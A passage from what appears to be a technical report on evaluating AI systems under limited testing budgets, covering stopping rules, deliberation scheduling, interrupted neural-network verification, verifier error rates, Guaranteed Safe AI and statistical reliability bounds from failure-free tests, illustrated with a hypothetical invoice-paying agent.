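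Which test the company should run also depends on its other options. Suppose, in another example adapted from Hay and colleagues, that it is considering two invoice agents. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out the true value of either costs 0.2. If the company's only alternative to the agents is worth nothing, it should test the first agent. A bad result for the second would not by itself change the choice, since even 0.25 is better than the first agent's average of zero. But if the company can instead keep its clerks, an option worth 1, it should test the second agent, because a bad result would now lead it to keep the clerks.

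### Looking one day ahead, or further

The simplest way to decide during testing is to compare stopping now with stopping after exactly one more step. Hansen and Zilberstein write this *one-step* or *myopic* estimate as

$$\mathrm{MEVC}(\Delta t)=\sum_{q'}\Pr(q'\mid q,\Delta t)\,U(q',t+\Delta t)-U(q,t)$$

Here $\Pr(q'\mid q,\Delta t)$ is the probability that quality moves from its current level $q$ to $q'$ after a further time $\Delta t$. Testing continues as long as the estimate is positive. For the table above, this rule gives three days, which is the best whole number of days.

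Hansen and Zilberstein proved that the one-step rule is optimal if computing the estimate takes negligible time and the estimate stays at or below zero once it gets there. The second condition holds if the expected gain from another step never increases as the result improves, and the cost of another step never decreases as time passes. The curve in the example meets both requirements.

If these assumptions don't hold, the one-step rule tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one test to change a decision. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), showed that the one-step assumption does not hold in general. Their Othello program relied on it and still soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule favours another test, the best possible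 rule does too. A company can therefore trust the rule when it favours continuing, but should consider the value of several more tests together before it accepts a recommendation to stop.

Suppose the invoice agent still has an expected loss of 6, mostly from faults that appear only in the month-end reconciliation. The testers need a day to build a copy of the reconciliation system, and the copy has a 50% chance of being close enough to the real system to use. If it is, a second day of testing and repair will reduce the expected loss by 5; otherwise, the second day will achieve nothing. Each day costs 1. Under the one-step rule, the testers would stop now, because the first day costs 1 and doesn't reduce the expected loss.

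To avoid this mistake, Hansen and Zilberstein use dynamic programming, which means solving the last decision first and working backwards. The value of being at quality $q$ at time $t$ is the better of stopping and continuing, where continuing assumes the best choice at every later step:

$$V(q,t)=\max\Big\{U(q,t),\ \sum_{q'}\Pr(q'\mid q,\Delta t)\,V(q',t+\Delta t)\Big\}$$

On the second morning, the testers gain 5 − 1 = 4 by continuing if the copy is usable, and do better to stop, for a gain of zero, if it is not. On the first morning, they therefore expect to gain 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, so they should begin. The calculation is small enough that they can do it in advance and consult the resulting table each day. The number of operations grows with the number of days and the square of the number of quality levels, so thirty days and ten levels require about 3,000. Horsch and Poole (1999), in *Estimating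 the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, instead estimated the value of further computing from a straight-line model fitted to earlier data.

So far, we have assumed that finding out whether the copy is usable takes no time, but an accountant might have to spend half a day comparing it with the real system. Hansen and Zilberstein account for the time spent checking with a rule that determines, at each check, how much longer to continue and whether to check again or stop at the end of that period. For the reconciliation test, the company has these choices.

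| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 |
| Work for one day, then stop | −1 |
| Work for two days without checking the copy | 0.5 |
| Work for one day, check the copy, continue only if it is usable | 1 minus the cost of the check |

Checking is worthwhile if it takes less than half a day's work, because it has a 50% chance of saving a wasted day. If it takes more than that, the testers should work for both days without checking. The same calculation applies to daily progress meetings in a safety evaluation. A meeting that takes testers away from their work is worthwhile only if it sometimes leads them to stop or do something else.

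### Dividing the days between risks

The company usually has several risks to examine and a limited number of days. Boddy and Dean (1989), in *Approximation Algorithms for Planning and Control*, call the corresponding problem for programs *deliberation scheduling*, which means dividing computing time among several anytime algorithms to maximize the overall expected value.

Suppose the agent's euro payments carry an expected loss of $8e^{-a/2}$ after $a$ days of testing, and its foreign-currency payments carry $4e^{-b/2}$ after $b$ days. The testers have six days, so $a+b=6$. They should spend each hour where it reduces the loss fastest. At the start, that is the euro payments, where testing reduces the loss by 4 a day, against 2 a day for foreign currency. After about 1.4 days, the rate for euro payments has also fallen to 2, and from then on the testers should divide their time equally.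 The condition for the best split is that both rates are equal at the end:

$$4e^{-a/2}=2e^{-b/2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad a-b=2\ln 2\approx 1.39$$

This gives about 3.7 days for euro payments and 2.3 for foreign-currency payments. Each then has a remaining loss of 1.26, for a total of 2.52. An even split of three days each leaves 2.68. Spending all six days on the larger risk would leave 4.40, mostly from the untested foreign-currency payments. Ignoring one risk is therefore much worse than testing both, and the even split is only slightly worse than the best one here, so a company that can't estimate its risks precisely loses little by dividing its time evenly.

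Dean and Boddy use this principle in an algorithm that cuts the available time into small slices and gives each slice to the task that would improve most from it. This works because returns diminish as a task gets more time. Moving an hour from a task that is improving slowly to one that is improving faster raises the total, until the rates are equal and no such move helps. Because returns diminish, a larger rearrangement can't help then either. The algorithm therefore never has to accept a smaller gain now to get a larger one later, or compare every possible division of the time.

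The problem is harder when tasks have different deadlines. Suppose the company wants the agent to start paying euro invoices after three days and foreign invoices after six. Testing euro payments on day four would be too late to prevent the first losses, so it has no value in this calculation. *Deliberation scheduling for problem solving in time-constrained environments* (Boddy and Dean, 1994) solves such problems with a method summarised in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019). The method starts at the latest deadline and works backwards. It gives each interval between deadlines to the task with the steepest improvement, choosing only from tasks whose results would still arrive in time. After filling all the intervals, it reorders the work so that the task with the earliest deadline comes first.

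For the invoice agent, only foreign-currency testing is useful in the last three days, so it gets all three. The first three days could go to either kind of testing. More foreign-currency testing, beyond the three days it already has, would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.45 a day, while testing euro payments reduces it by 4 a day at first and still by 0.89 a day at the end of the third day. Euro payments therefore get all of the first three days. This is the even split, with an expected loss of 2.68, of which about 0.15 is due to the early start for euro payments. If they started after four days, the deadline would add nothing to the loss, because the best split gives them only 3.7 days of testing.

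Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach (2003), in *Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments*, applied deliberation scheduling to a system that builds control plans for unmanned aircraft and uses formal verification to check that specified failures can't occur. Each phase of a mission has its own threats and goals, and a plan for a phase is useless once that phase is over. The system usually can't produce the best plan for every phase in time, so it has to choose which plan to improve next. Finding the optimal choice takes too long, and a greedy method, which makes the best immediate choice, was a good compromise in the team's earlier experiments. But it can miss a less important task that has to be done soon, even when the more important one could wait. Giving less weight to later benefits helped avoid some of these mistakes.

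Sometimes the aim is to reach a verdict as cheaply as possible rather than to reduce the loss. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) presents VERACITY, a tool for systems whose components can be tested separately. One example is a remote-care system that sends a patient's vital signs to an analysis service and can then call a pharmacy or an alarm service. The system must meet three requirements, one of which is that fewer than 4% of requests end in a service failure. After each round of tests, VERACITY calculates a range for each failure probability. It then focuses the next round on the components that matter most to the unsettled requirements, taking the cost of each test into account. It drops confirmed requirements and gives priority to any that seem likely to fail, since a single violation settles the overall verdict.

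In a simulated comparison, VERACITY confirmed all three requirements at a testing cost of 55,000, while dividing the budget evenly required 125,000. No method can guarantee the lowest cost, because the best order of testing depends on what the tests will find. If a system needs two services and one of them never works, testing that one first would settle the verdict almost immediately, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. Checking the ranges after every round also affects how often the verdict is wrong, which is a separate statistical problem. If the budget runs out before the ranges are narrow enough, the tool reports "budget exhausted", which is neither a pass nor a failure.

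### Tests that return nothing until they finish

The steepest-improvement method fails when a test produces no result until it is complete. Shperberg and colleagues give the example of two plans that each need five more minutes of computing and both expire in six. If the planner divides the time equally, neither plan will be ready, so it should spend all the time on one. The invoice company faces the same problem if it has six days and two month-end simulations that each take four.

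Scheduling such tests is a packing problem. Suppose a company has six days. One test takes four days and would prevent a loss of 5, while two others take three days each and would each prevent a loss of 3. The four-day test prevents the most loss per day, but it leaves only two days, too few for either of the others. The two shorter tests fill the six days exactly and together prevent a loss of 6. Shperberg and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This is a serious obstacle for a planning program that must choose among thousands of options in milliseconds. A company with ten risk areas has at most 1,024 combinations, which a laptop can compare instantly, so its main difficulty is estimating how much loss each test would prevent.

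Dean and Boddy also assume that the values of the separate tasks add up and that switching between tasks takes no time. Neither assumption is quite true of a safety evaluation. Euro and foreign-currency payments share most of their software, so a repair for one may remove a fault in the other, and a team that changes subject every few hours loses time finding its place again. Boddy and Dean discuss a robot courier whose tasks depend on each other, since the time worth spending on planning each leg of the route depends on how well the robot has first ordered its deliveries. They schedule twice, once with rough expectations before the deliveries are ordered and again afterwards. Evaluators could also divide the days roughly at the start and revise the division once the first tests show which parts of the agent are connected.

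### When the profile is wrong

All of these calculations depend on an estimate of how fast testing reduces the expected loss. Suppose the company believes that the loss falls as $8e^{-t/2}$, but it actually falls half as fast, as $8e^{-t/4}$. The company stops after 2.8 days, believing that the remaining loss is 2 when it is 4. With these numbers, 2.8 days happens to be the right time to stop on the true curve too, because the rate of improvement, $2e^{-t/4}$, reaches 1 then. A reviewer who checked only whether the company tested for long enough would therefore find nothing wrong. But if the agent saves 3, the company expects a net gain of 1 from releasing it when it should expect a net loss of 1.

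A more sophisticated stopping rule can do worse than a simpler one if its assumptions are wrong. Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, compared three ways of deciding when to stop optimisation programs, using data on delivery routes and factory schedules. They scored each method by dividing the lowest total cost possible with hindsight by the method's actual total cost, so a perfect score is 1. They varied the price of computing time, and the worst average scores were as follows.

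| Method | Delivery routes | Factory schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Running time fixed in advance from an average curve | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Dynamic programming based on current quality | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Dynamic programming based on the whole history of the run | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A score of 0.07 means costs roughly fourteen times higher than necessary. Hansen and Zilberstein proposed the method based on current quality, which is optimal if future improvement depends only on how good the result is now. In these experiments it didn't, so the method couldn't distinguish a run that had levelled off from one that was still improving, and it often let the program run for too long. A safety team has the same problem if it looks only at the number of faults found, because the total is the same whether it found two on the first day and none since, or one yesterday and another this morning.

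The method that uses the whole history needs far more data. Larson and Sandholm built their profiles from 1,000 earlier runs for the delivery routes and 10,000 for the schedules. With as few as 50 runs, all three methods did worse, though their ranking stayed the same. An AI company has far fewer comparable evaluations to learn from, and its systems change between them. It therefore makes sense to repeat the calculation with a slower and a faster curve, and to treat a release as unproven if only the faster curve justifies it.

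### When the developer sets the budget

The calculations also assume that whoever decides when to stop bears the whole loss. Suppose suppliers who are paid late or not at all would bear half of the loss from the invoice agent's faults. The developer's own expected loss is then $4e^{-t/2}$, and it stops testing after 1.4 days instead of 2.8. Its own remaining expected loss is 2, but the total is 4. If the agent saves the developer 3, the developer gains 1 by releasing it, but the developer and suppliers together lose 1. If suppliers bear three quarters of the loss, the developer has no reason to test at all, because even the first hour of testing costs it as much as it gains.

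This can happen even if the developer is honest, because it follows the same rule as before but counts its own losses instead of everyone's. Making it pay for suppliers' losses would correct the calculation, if it can afford them and suppliers can show what caused them. Otherwise, someone who doesn't gain from the release has to set the acceptable loss, preferably before testing begins, because a developer that is already late has a reason to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

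The same person also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. VERACITY's "budget exhausted" leaves the question open, and a company could treat it either as a reason to wait or as permission to proceed because the testers found no violation. If it counts as permission, a developer can get approval fastest by setting a small budget.

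## Formal verification that runs out of time

When a verification tool runs out of time, it returns *unknown*, meaning that it has neither proved the property nor found a counterexample (an input for which the property fails). But most tools for neural networks work through a problem piece by piece, and they have often settled many of the pieces by the time they stop.

### Branch and bound

Suppose the invoice company adds a small neural network that calculates a fraud score from a few numbers, such as the payment amount and the number of days since the supplier changed its bank details. Any payment that scores above 0.8 goes to a clerk. The company wants to prove that every payment above €10,000 to an account less than a week old scores above 0.8. Like most properties these tools can check, this one consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the output.

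The usual method for such problems is *branch and bound*. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, illustrate it with a network small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −2 and 2, and it calculates

$$a=\max(x_1+x_2,\,0),\qquad b=\max(-x_1-x_2,\,0),\qquad y=-a-b$$

The function $\max(t,0)$, known as a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The goal is to prove that $y$ is always above −5.

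The tool starts by bounding the output over the whole region. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between −4 and 4, so $a$ and $b$ are each at most 4, and $y$ is at least −8. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it allows for $a$ and $b$ both being 4, when one of them is always zero. The tool therefore splits the region in two and calculates a new bound for each half, where the ranges are narrower. If the bound for a half is above −5, the tool has proved the property there. If not, it splits that half again. It also runs the network on individual inputs, and stops with a counterexample if one of them gives −5 or less.

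Suppose the tool runs out of time after the following steps.

| Region | Largest possible $a$ | Largest possible $b$ | Lower bound on $y$ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 4 | 4 | −8 | split |
| $x_1\le 0$ | 2 | 4 | −6 | split |
| $x_1\le 0,\ x_2\le 0$ | 0 | 4 | −4 | proved |
| $x_1\le 0,\ x_2\ge 0$ | 2 | 2 | −4 | proved |
| $x_1\ge 0$ | 4 | 2 | −6 | open |

The tool has proved the property for half of the inputs and left the other half undecided. It also has a valid lower bound of −6 on the output over all inputs, which is the lowest of the bounds for the three regions that the inputs are now split into. Any input it has tried gives an upper bound on the lowest output. For example, setting both inputs to 1 gives an output of −2, so the lowest output is between −6 and −2. The actual value is −4. One more split would have completed the proof, but nobody could have known this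 from the table.

The tool can also split on a hidden unit instead of an input. If $x_1+x_2$ is positive, $b$ is zero, and if it is negative, $a$ is zero. The bound is −4 in both cases, so a single split proves the property. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting the inputs works well for small networks with few inputs, while larger networks, such as those that classify images, need splits on hidden units. Once the tool has fixed every ReLU as on or off, only linear problems remain, and it can solve those exactly, so the method is complete. But 50 undecided units have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, and a tool that can't rule out most of them early will run out of time.

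Results from finished regions can help a tool with the open ones. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that has proved a property for all inputs that leave two particular hidden units off. Any counterexample must then switch on at least one of the two, and the tool can add this as a constraint in every other region. Ordinary branch and bound doesn't use this information.

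### 960 regions out of 1,000

Suppose the tool has divided the fraud-scoring network's inputs into 1,000 regions, each containing 0.1% of the payments the property applies to. When time runs out, it has proved the property for 960 regions and found no counterexample in the other 40.

The claim that the network is safe for all inputs remains unproved. But any failure has to be in one of the 40 open regions, so if payments keep arriving in the same proportions,

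$$\Pr(\text{failure})\;\le\;\sum_{\text{open regions}}\Pr(\text{region})\;=\;40\times 0.001\;=\;0.04$$

This worst case assumes that every payment in the open regions fails. The true rate could be zero. If the company makes 5,000 such payments a year, the bound allows an average of up to 200 failures a year, which may well be too many. Testers could try to lower the figure by sampling payments from the open regions, since they would learn nothing new from testing the other 960.

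The calculation assumes that a payment is equally likely to fall in each region. A tool that keeps halving the input ranges produces regions of similar size, but these can contain very different numbers of payments. If the 40 open regions include the most common amounts, they could contain 30% of the payments, and the bound would be 30%. The company therefore has to weight the regions using its payment records before it can use the result.

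As with the signature proof that covered only euro invoices, the bound doesn't hold against a fraudster, who can look for one input that gets too low a score and use it every time. The proof then shows only that a successful attack has to come from one of the 40 regions, but the company can use this by sending every payment in those regions to a clerk, whatever its score. The proof would then cover every payment that the network decides alone, no matter who sent it. The fraudster could still swamp the clerk with payments from those regions, and the proof does not cover the clerk's judgement.

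Finding a counterexample would have the opposite effect, disproving the claim about all inputs but leaving the 4% bound intact.

### Closing in on a limit

Sometimes the question is how large a disturbance a network can tolerate. The *robustness radius* of an input $x_0$ is the smallest distance at which a changed input can get a different answer:

$$\varepsilon^*=\inf\{\varepsilon\ge 0:\ \text{some } x \text{ with } \lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ gets a different answer}\}$$

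*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to find a network's robustness radius, the size up to which no input change alters its answer. A program calls a verifier repeatedly and halves the range of possible values each time. Suppose the verifier proves that no change of up to 0.04 alters the answer, then finds an altered answer within 0.06. The radius is between those two values. If the next query, at 0.05, times out, the range stays at 0.04 to 0.06, which is still correct but less precise than the user wanted. A program that treated the timeout as a proof would report a range of 0.05 to 0.06, which might be false.

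Elsaleh and colleagues saved time by reusing part of the work from one query in the next. If the verifier has shown that a certain combination of hidden units can't lead to a different answer within 0.06, the same is true within 0.05, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. They tried this on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, aiming for a precision of 0.001. Without reuse, the program determined 160 of the radii before the time limit. Reuse raised the number to 185 and cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. For more than 800 images, even the improved method could give only a range wider than 0.001.

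### How researchers count unknowns

In the same paper, the verifier did far better at proving properties of a controller for docking spacecraft. Each attempt initially had five seconds. If it timed out, the program split the input region in half and allowed each part 50% more time, up to a total of 20 minutes. Of 491 problems that needed splitting, the basic version failed to finish two and the improved version finished all of them. A single tool's timeout rate can therefore range from zero to over 80%, depending on the network, the property and the time limit.

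Timeouts also affect the statistics that researchers report. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares two ways of finding circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole. One way chooses circuits by testing sample images, and the other by formal proof. A verifier then had 45 seconds to determine whether each circuit would still match the full network if the images changed slightly. The paper reports robustness only for the cases in which this check on the sample-based circuit finished. The check timed out in 1% of cases on two of the image datasets, 1.6% on a dataset of traffic signs, and 5% on TaxiNet, a set of runway images.

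For TaxiNet, the reported share of sample-based circuits that were robust was 9.5%, which corresponds to 9 of the 95 cases that finished out of 100. The share of all 100 would be 9% if none of the five unfinished circuits was robust and 14% if all five were. Leaving them out makes little difference here, because the circuits chosen by proof were all robust.

With more timeouts, leaving out the unfinished cases could change the conclusion. Suppose 120 of the 160 radii in the digit experiment had been above some required minimum. That would be 75% of the finished cases, but the share of all 1,000 images could be anywhere from 12% to 96%. The finished cases are also not a random sample, since they are the ones that were easy enough for the verifier to finish in time.

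Another approach is to count every unknown as a failure. Elsaleh and colleagues did this in a third task, explaining a network's decision by finding a small set of pixels that guarantees it regardless of the rest of the image. If the verifier timed out while checking whether some pixels could be dropped, the program kept them. The resulting set may be larger than necessary, but it still guarantees the decision.

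In the 2026 edition of the annual competition for neural network verifiers, a correct verdict earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" scored zero (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A guess therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. The final scores don't measure how many problems are still open, because the organisers gave the tool with the most points on each set of problems a score of 100 and scaled the others to match. A tool that settled 30 problems out of 100 would still score 100 if no other tool earned more points.

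### Wrong verdicts

The discussion so far assumes that a property holds whenever a tool reports that it has proved it. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for eight tools that verify C programs in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. These tools analyse the code that runs a network, so unlike most neural network verifiers, they account for rounding. The team built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 tasks ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks. They established most of the correct answers in advance, either by building the task around a known answer or by trying every possible input. Each tool had 15 minutes per task.

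| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Timed out | Other inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 539 | 211 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 243 | 472 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 482 | 371 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 292 | 583 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 754 | 110 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 4 | 894 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 390 | 513 |

On average, 11% of the verdicts were correct, 3% were wrong, and the rest were inconclusive. More than one in five of the definite verdicts were wrong. The number of timeouts is a poor guide to a tool's usefulness. 2LS timed out on only four tasks but gave up on nearly all the others, usually because it detected a mathematical function it doesn't support.

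Most of the errors were false alarms, in which a tool reported a failure that can't occur. More dangerously, 10 of the 34 programs that PeSCo declared safe were unsafe.

Almost all the wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread much more evenly over the 15 minutes. A quick answer may therefore mean the tool has skipped something. For example, many of CBMC's false alarms arose because it didn't have the code for certain mathematical functions and assumed they could return almost any number. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25.

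Errors of this kind can go unnoticed for years. Manino and colleagues also ran old versions of ESBMC, a tool they help develop, on the same tasks. The 2022 version wrongly declared 234 programs safe because its developers had implemented one of its proof methods incorrectly. They discovered the error only after releasing an earlier version of the benchmark. The 2024 version made no errors, the 2025 version made ten, and the 2026 version again made none but solved fewer tasks.

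A reported failure is fairly easy to check by running the program on the input in question, but a reported proof comes with no such input. In the neural network competition, the correct answers are generally unknown, so the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Even then, rounding can make the result ambiguous. Ladner and colleagues gave full points for a counterexample that violated the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but didn't count it against a tool that had claimed a proof, so two tools could give opposite verdicts on the same problem and both earn full points.

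Developers can look for false proofs by running a network on sample inputs and checking that every result lies within the bounds the tool calculated. A result outside those bounds reveals an error in the tool. ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, runs this check automatically. Before the invoice company relies on its 960 proved regions, it should also try the tool on versions of the network with planted failures. If the tool certifies one of those as safe, the company cannot rely on the 4% bound.

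### Handing on unfinished work

In the conditional model checking of Beyer and colleagues, a tool reports the condition under which it has proved a program safe. A second tool can also use that condition to continue where the first stopped. In their example of a program with two branches, the first tool could verify the branch that counts to a million but not the one that multiplies 5 by 6. Another tool, which tracks the actual values of variables, can easily do the multiplication, but it would have to go through the loop a million times and would probably run out of time or memory. Given the first tool's condition, it skips the loop and checks only the multiplication. Together the tools prove the whole program safe, which neither could do alone.

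Users can also set conditions in advance. A tool may get stuck in a long loop and never reach an obvious error after it. If the user limits how many times the tool goes round the loop, it can move on and find the error within seconds. If it finds none, its result holds only for executions within that limit, and the condition records this. Beyer and colleagues also suggest using conditions to compare two tools that failed to finish, because the tool that needs the weaker condition has proved more.

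For the fraud-scoring network, the condition is the list of 40 open regions. The company could give this list to a different verifier, its testers, or the programmer who writes the rule that sends payments to a clerk.

Managers may prefer a coverage percentage to a conditional result. In *Verification Coverage*, Castaño, Braberman and colleagues (2017) tried to define such a percentage for interrupted proofs and found that the obvious measure, the share of statements examined, is misleading. For example, suppose a program counts to a million and then always fails. A tool that stops during the loop has examined almost every statement, so its coverage looks high, but the only possible execution ends in failure. Code that can never run also distorts the figure, because a tool may count it as examined.

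They therefore count a statement as covered only if it appears in the examined part of a complete execution that ends without breaking the safety property. The program that always fails has no such execution, so its coverage is zero. Calculating coverage exactly often took several times as long as the original proof attempt, so Castaño and colleagues instead generated up to ten complete executions and counted the statements that these confirmed. The resulting figure can be too low but never too high. The verifier appeared from its own records to have covered 1,609 lines of a 16,188-line device driver, and nine executions confirmed 1,077 of them. The true coverage was therefore between about 7% and 10%.

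For another program, 15 minutes of verification produced no verdict. To measure coverage, the researchers then had the tool search for complete executions, and it found a real failure in 23 seconds.

Even the corrected percentage is much weaker than a proof, because a statement counts as covered after one successful execution, although it may fail with other values. So 96% statement coverage doesn't show that the failure rate is at most 4%. That calculation worked for the fraud-scoring network because the tool had proved the property for every input in 96% of the cases.

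### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee has three components: a *safety specification* of what the system must not bring about, a *world model* of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *verifier* that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, so an unfinished proof could also provide a guarantee.

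People disagree about whether this could ever work for frontier models. One problem is their size. Manino and colleagues note that the best tools can prove some properties of networks with more than a million neurons, but going beyond a few million is still difficult. The properties are also simple, such as whether small changes to an image affect its label. Supporters can reply that developers can instead verify the software around the model, such as the signature rule in the payment software, and that this doesn't get harder as the model grows.

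Formal verification works only for harms that someone can define in terms of what the software does. Designers can specify that no payment above €10,000 leaves without a signature, but not that the agent never helps anyone commit fraud, because the same invoice can be honest or fraudulent depending on what the supplier has delivered. The proposal lets designers use a set or a probability distribution of specifications instead of a single one. That helps if they are unsure which of several definitions is right, but not if all of them leave out the same harm.

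A similar objection applies to the world model, since a proof is no use if the model omits whatever causes the harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the model only has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overestimate what could happen where possible. This seems achievable for the signature rule, because the model needs to describe how the bank accepts instructions and can assume that suppliers may send anything. For a general assistant that advises millions of people, the relevant effects include what those people do next, and nobody has a model of that behavior that is both reliable and precise.

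Overestimating also has a drawback, as in the case of the fraud-scoring network. If the company assumes in its world model that next year's payments will resemble last year's, the bound is 4%, but it fails as soon as a fraudster learns which regions are open. If the company instead allows for a fraudster who can send any payment, the bound is valid but rises to 100%, because the fraudster might choose an open region every time. To lower it, the company has to finish the proof for the 40 regions or stop the network from deciding payments in them.

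## What a run of tests without failures can support

The company has no proof for the fraud-scoring network's 40 open regions, and it can't expect one for the agent's judgement. It can still run tests, and if none of them fails, the results set an upper limit on how often failures occur, provided the tests resemble real use and don't depend on one another.

### The bound after n clean tests

Suppose the agent fails with probability $p$ on each invoice, independently of the others. It then passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is high, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Testers therefore pick a small probability $\alpha$, usually 5%, and rule out every failure rate that would produce a clean record less often than that. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies $(1-p)^n=\alpha$, so

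$$p_{\max}=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For $\alpha=0.05$, taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is about $3/n$. At 99% confidence, it is about $4.6/n$.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
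| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

A thousand clean tests are compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 3,000 in a million uses, and the test record can't show where in that range the true rate lies. Lowering the upper bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many clean tests.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$, testers who use this method will report a bound below $p$ at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's failure rate is below the bound. To claim that, the testers would also need to judge how likely each possible failure rate was before testing.

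*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without failure, which supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. For this conclusion to hold, the testers must choose each case with the same probability as it has in real use and recognise every failure.

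Independence between tests matters just as much. Suppose the evaluators wrote their 400 hijacking invoices from 20 templates, changing only names and amounts, and the agent treats all the invoices from one template alike. They then have 20 independent tests rather than 400, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.75% to 14%. The evaluators must also fix the number of tests in advance, because some ways of deciding when to stop require a different method of calculating the bound.

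If a test fails and the developers repair the fault, they may want to restart the count of successful tests at zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recall a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume the repair changed nothing. If testers initially treat all failure rates as equally likely and want 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will all succeed, they need 4,602 tests if none fails and 9,229 if one does.

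### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

For some systems, even millions of tests would be far too few. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This requirement is reasonable because, at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime.

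Littlewood and Strigini use a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a *prior*, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. To represent an observer with no relevant knowledge, they treat all rates $\lambda$ as equally likely. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that the system runs for a further $t$ hours without one is

$$R(t)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

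Setting $t=t_0$ gives a probability of one half, so an observer who has seen 1,000 hours without a failure can give even odds that the next 1,000 will also pass without one. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing, which would take 114 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

An observer with a more favourable prior needs less testing, but most of their final confidence then comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has run for 1,000. An observer who now believes that the system meets this requirement could have started with 45.8% confidence that it would last a million hours, which the test raised to 50%.

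They then ask whether other evidence could justify such a strong prior, such as the record of the development method. If the method has succeeded in all $n$ earlier projects, and the observer began with no view about it, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Combining a good development record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but in their view not dramatically more. Better statistics wouldn't solve the problem, because there is too little evidence. Individual software faults can also be extremely rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

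The argument still applies, although testing now takes far less time. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that fast computers can simulate huge numbers of tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results recognises every failure. The invoice company could run a million simulated invoices over a weekend and obtain a bound of three failures in a million. But if the simulated mail server strips attachments, the bound does not cover instructions hidden in them. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limit that some readers attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

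Many uses of AI have requirements modest enough to test. Showing that the agent double-pays fewer than one in 10,000 invoices takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in a billion conversations would take about three billion such tests.

### Adding a limited belief

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a compromise between assuming no prior knowledge and stating a complete prior. An expert states only the few beliefs they can defend, and the assessor uses the worst prior consistent with those beliefs. In the version by Bishop and colleagues, the expert states only that, with confidence $1-x$, the probability of failure is at most $y$.

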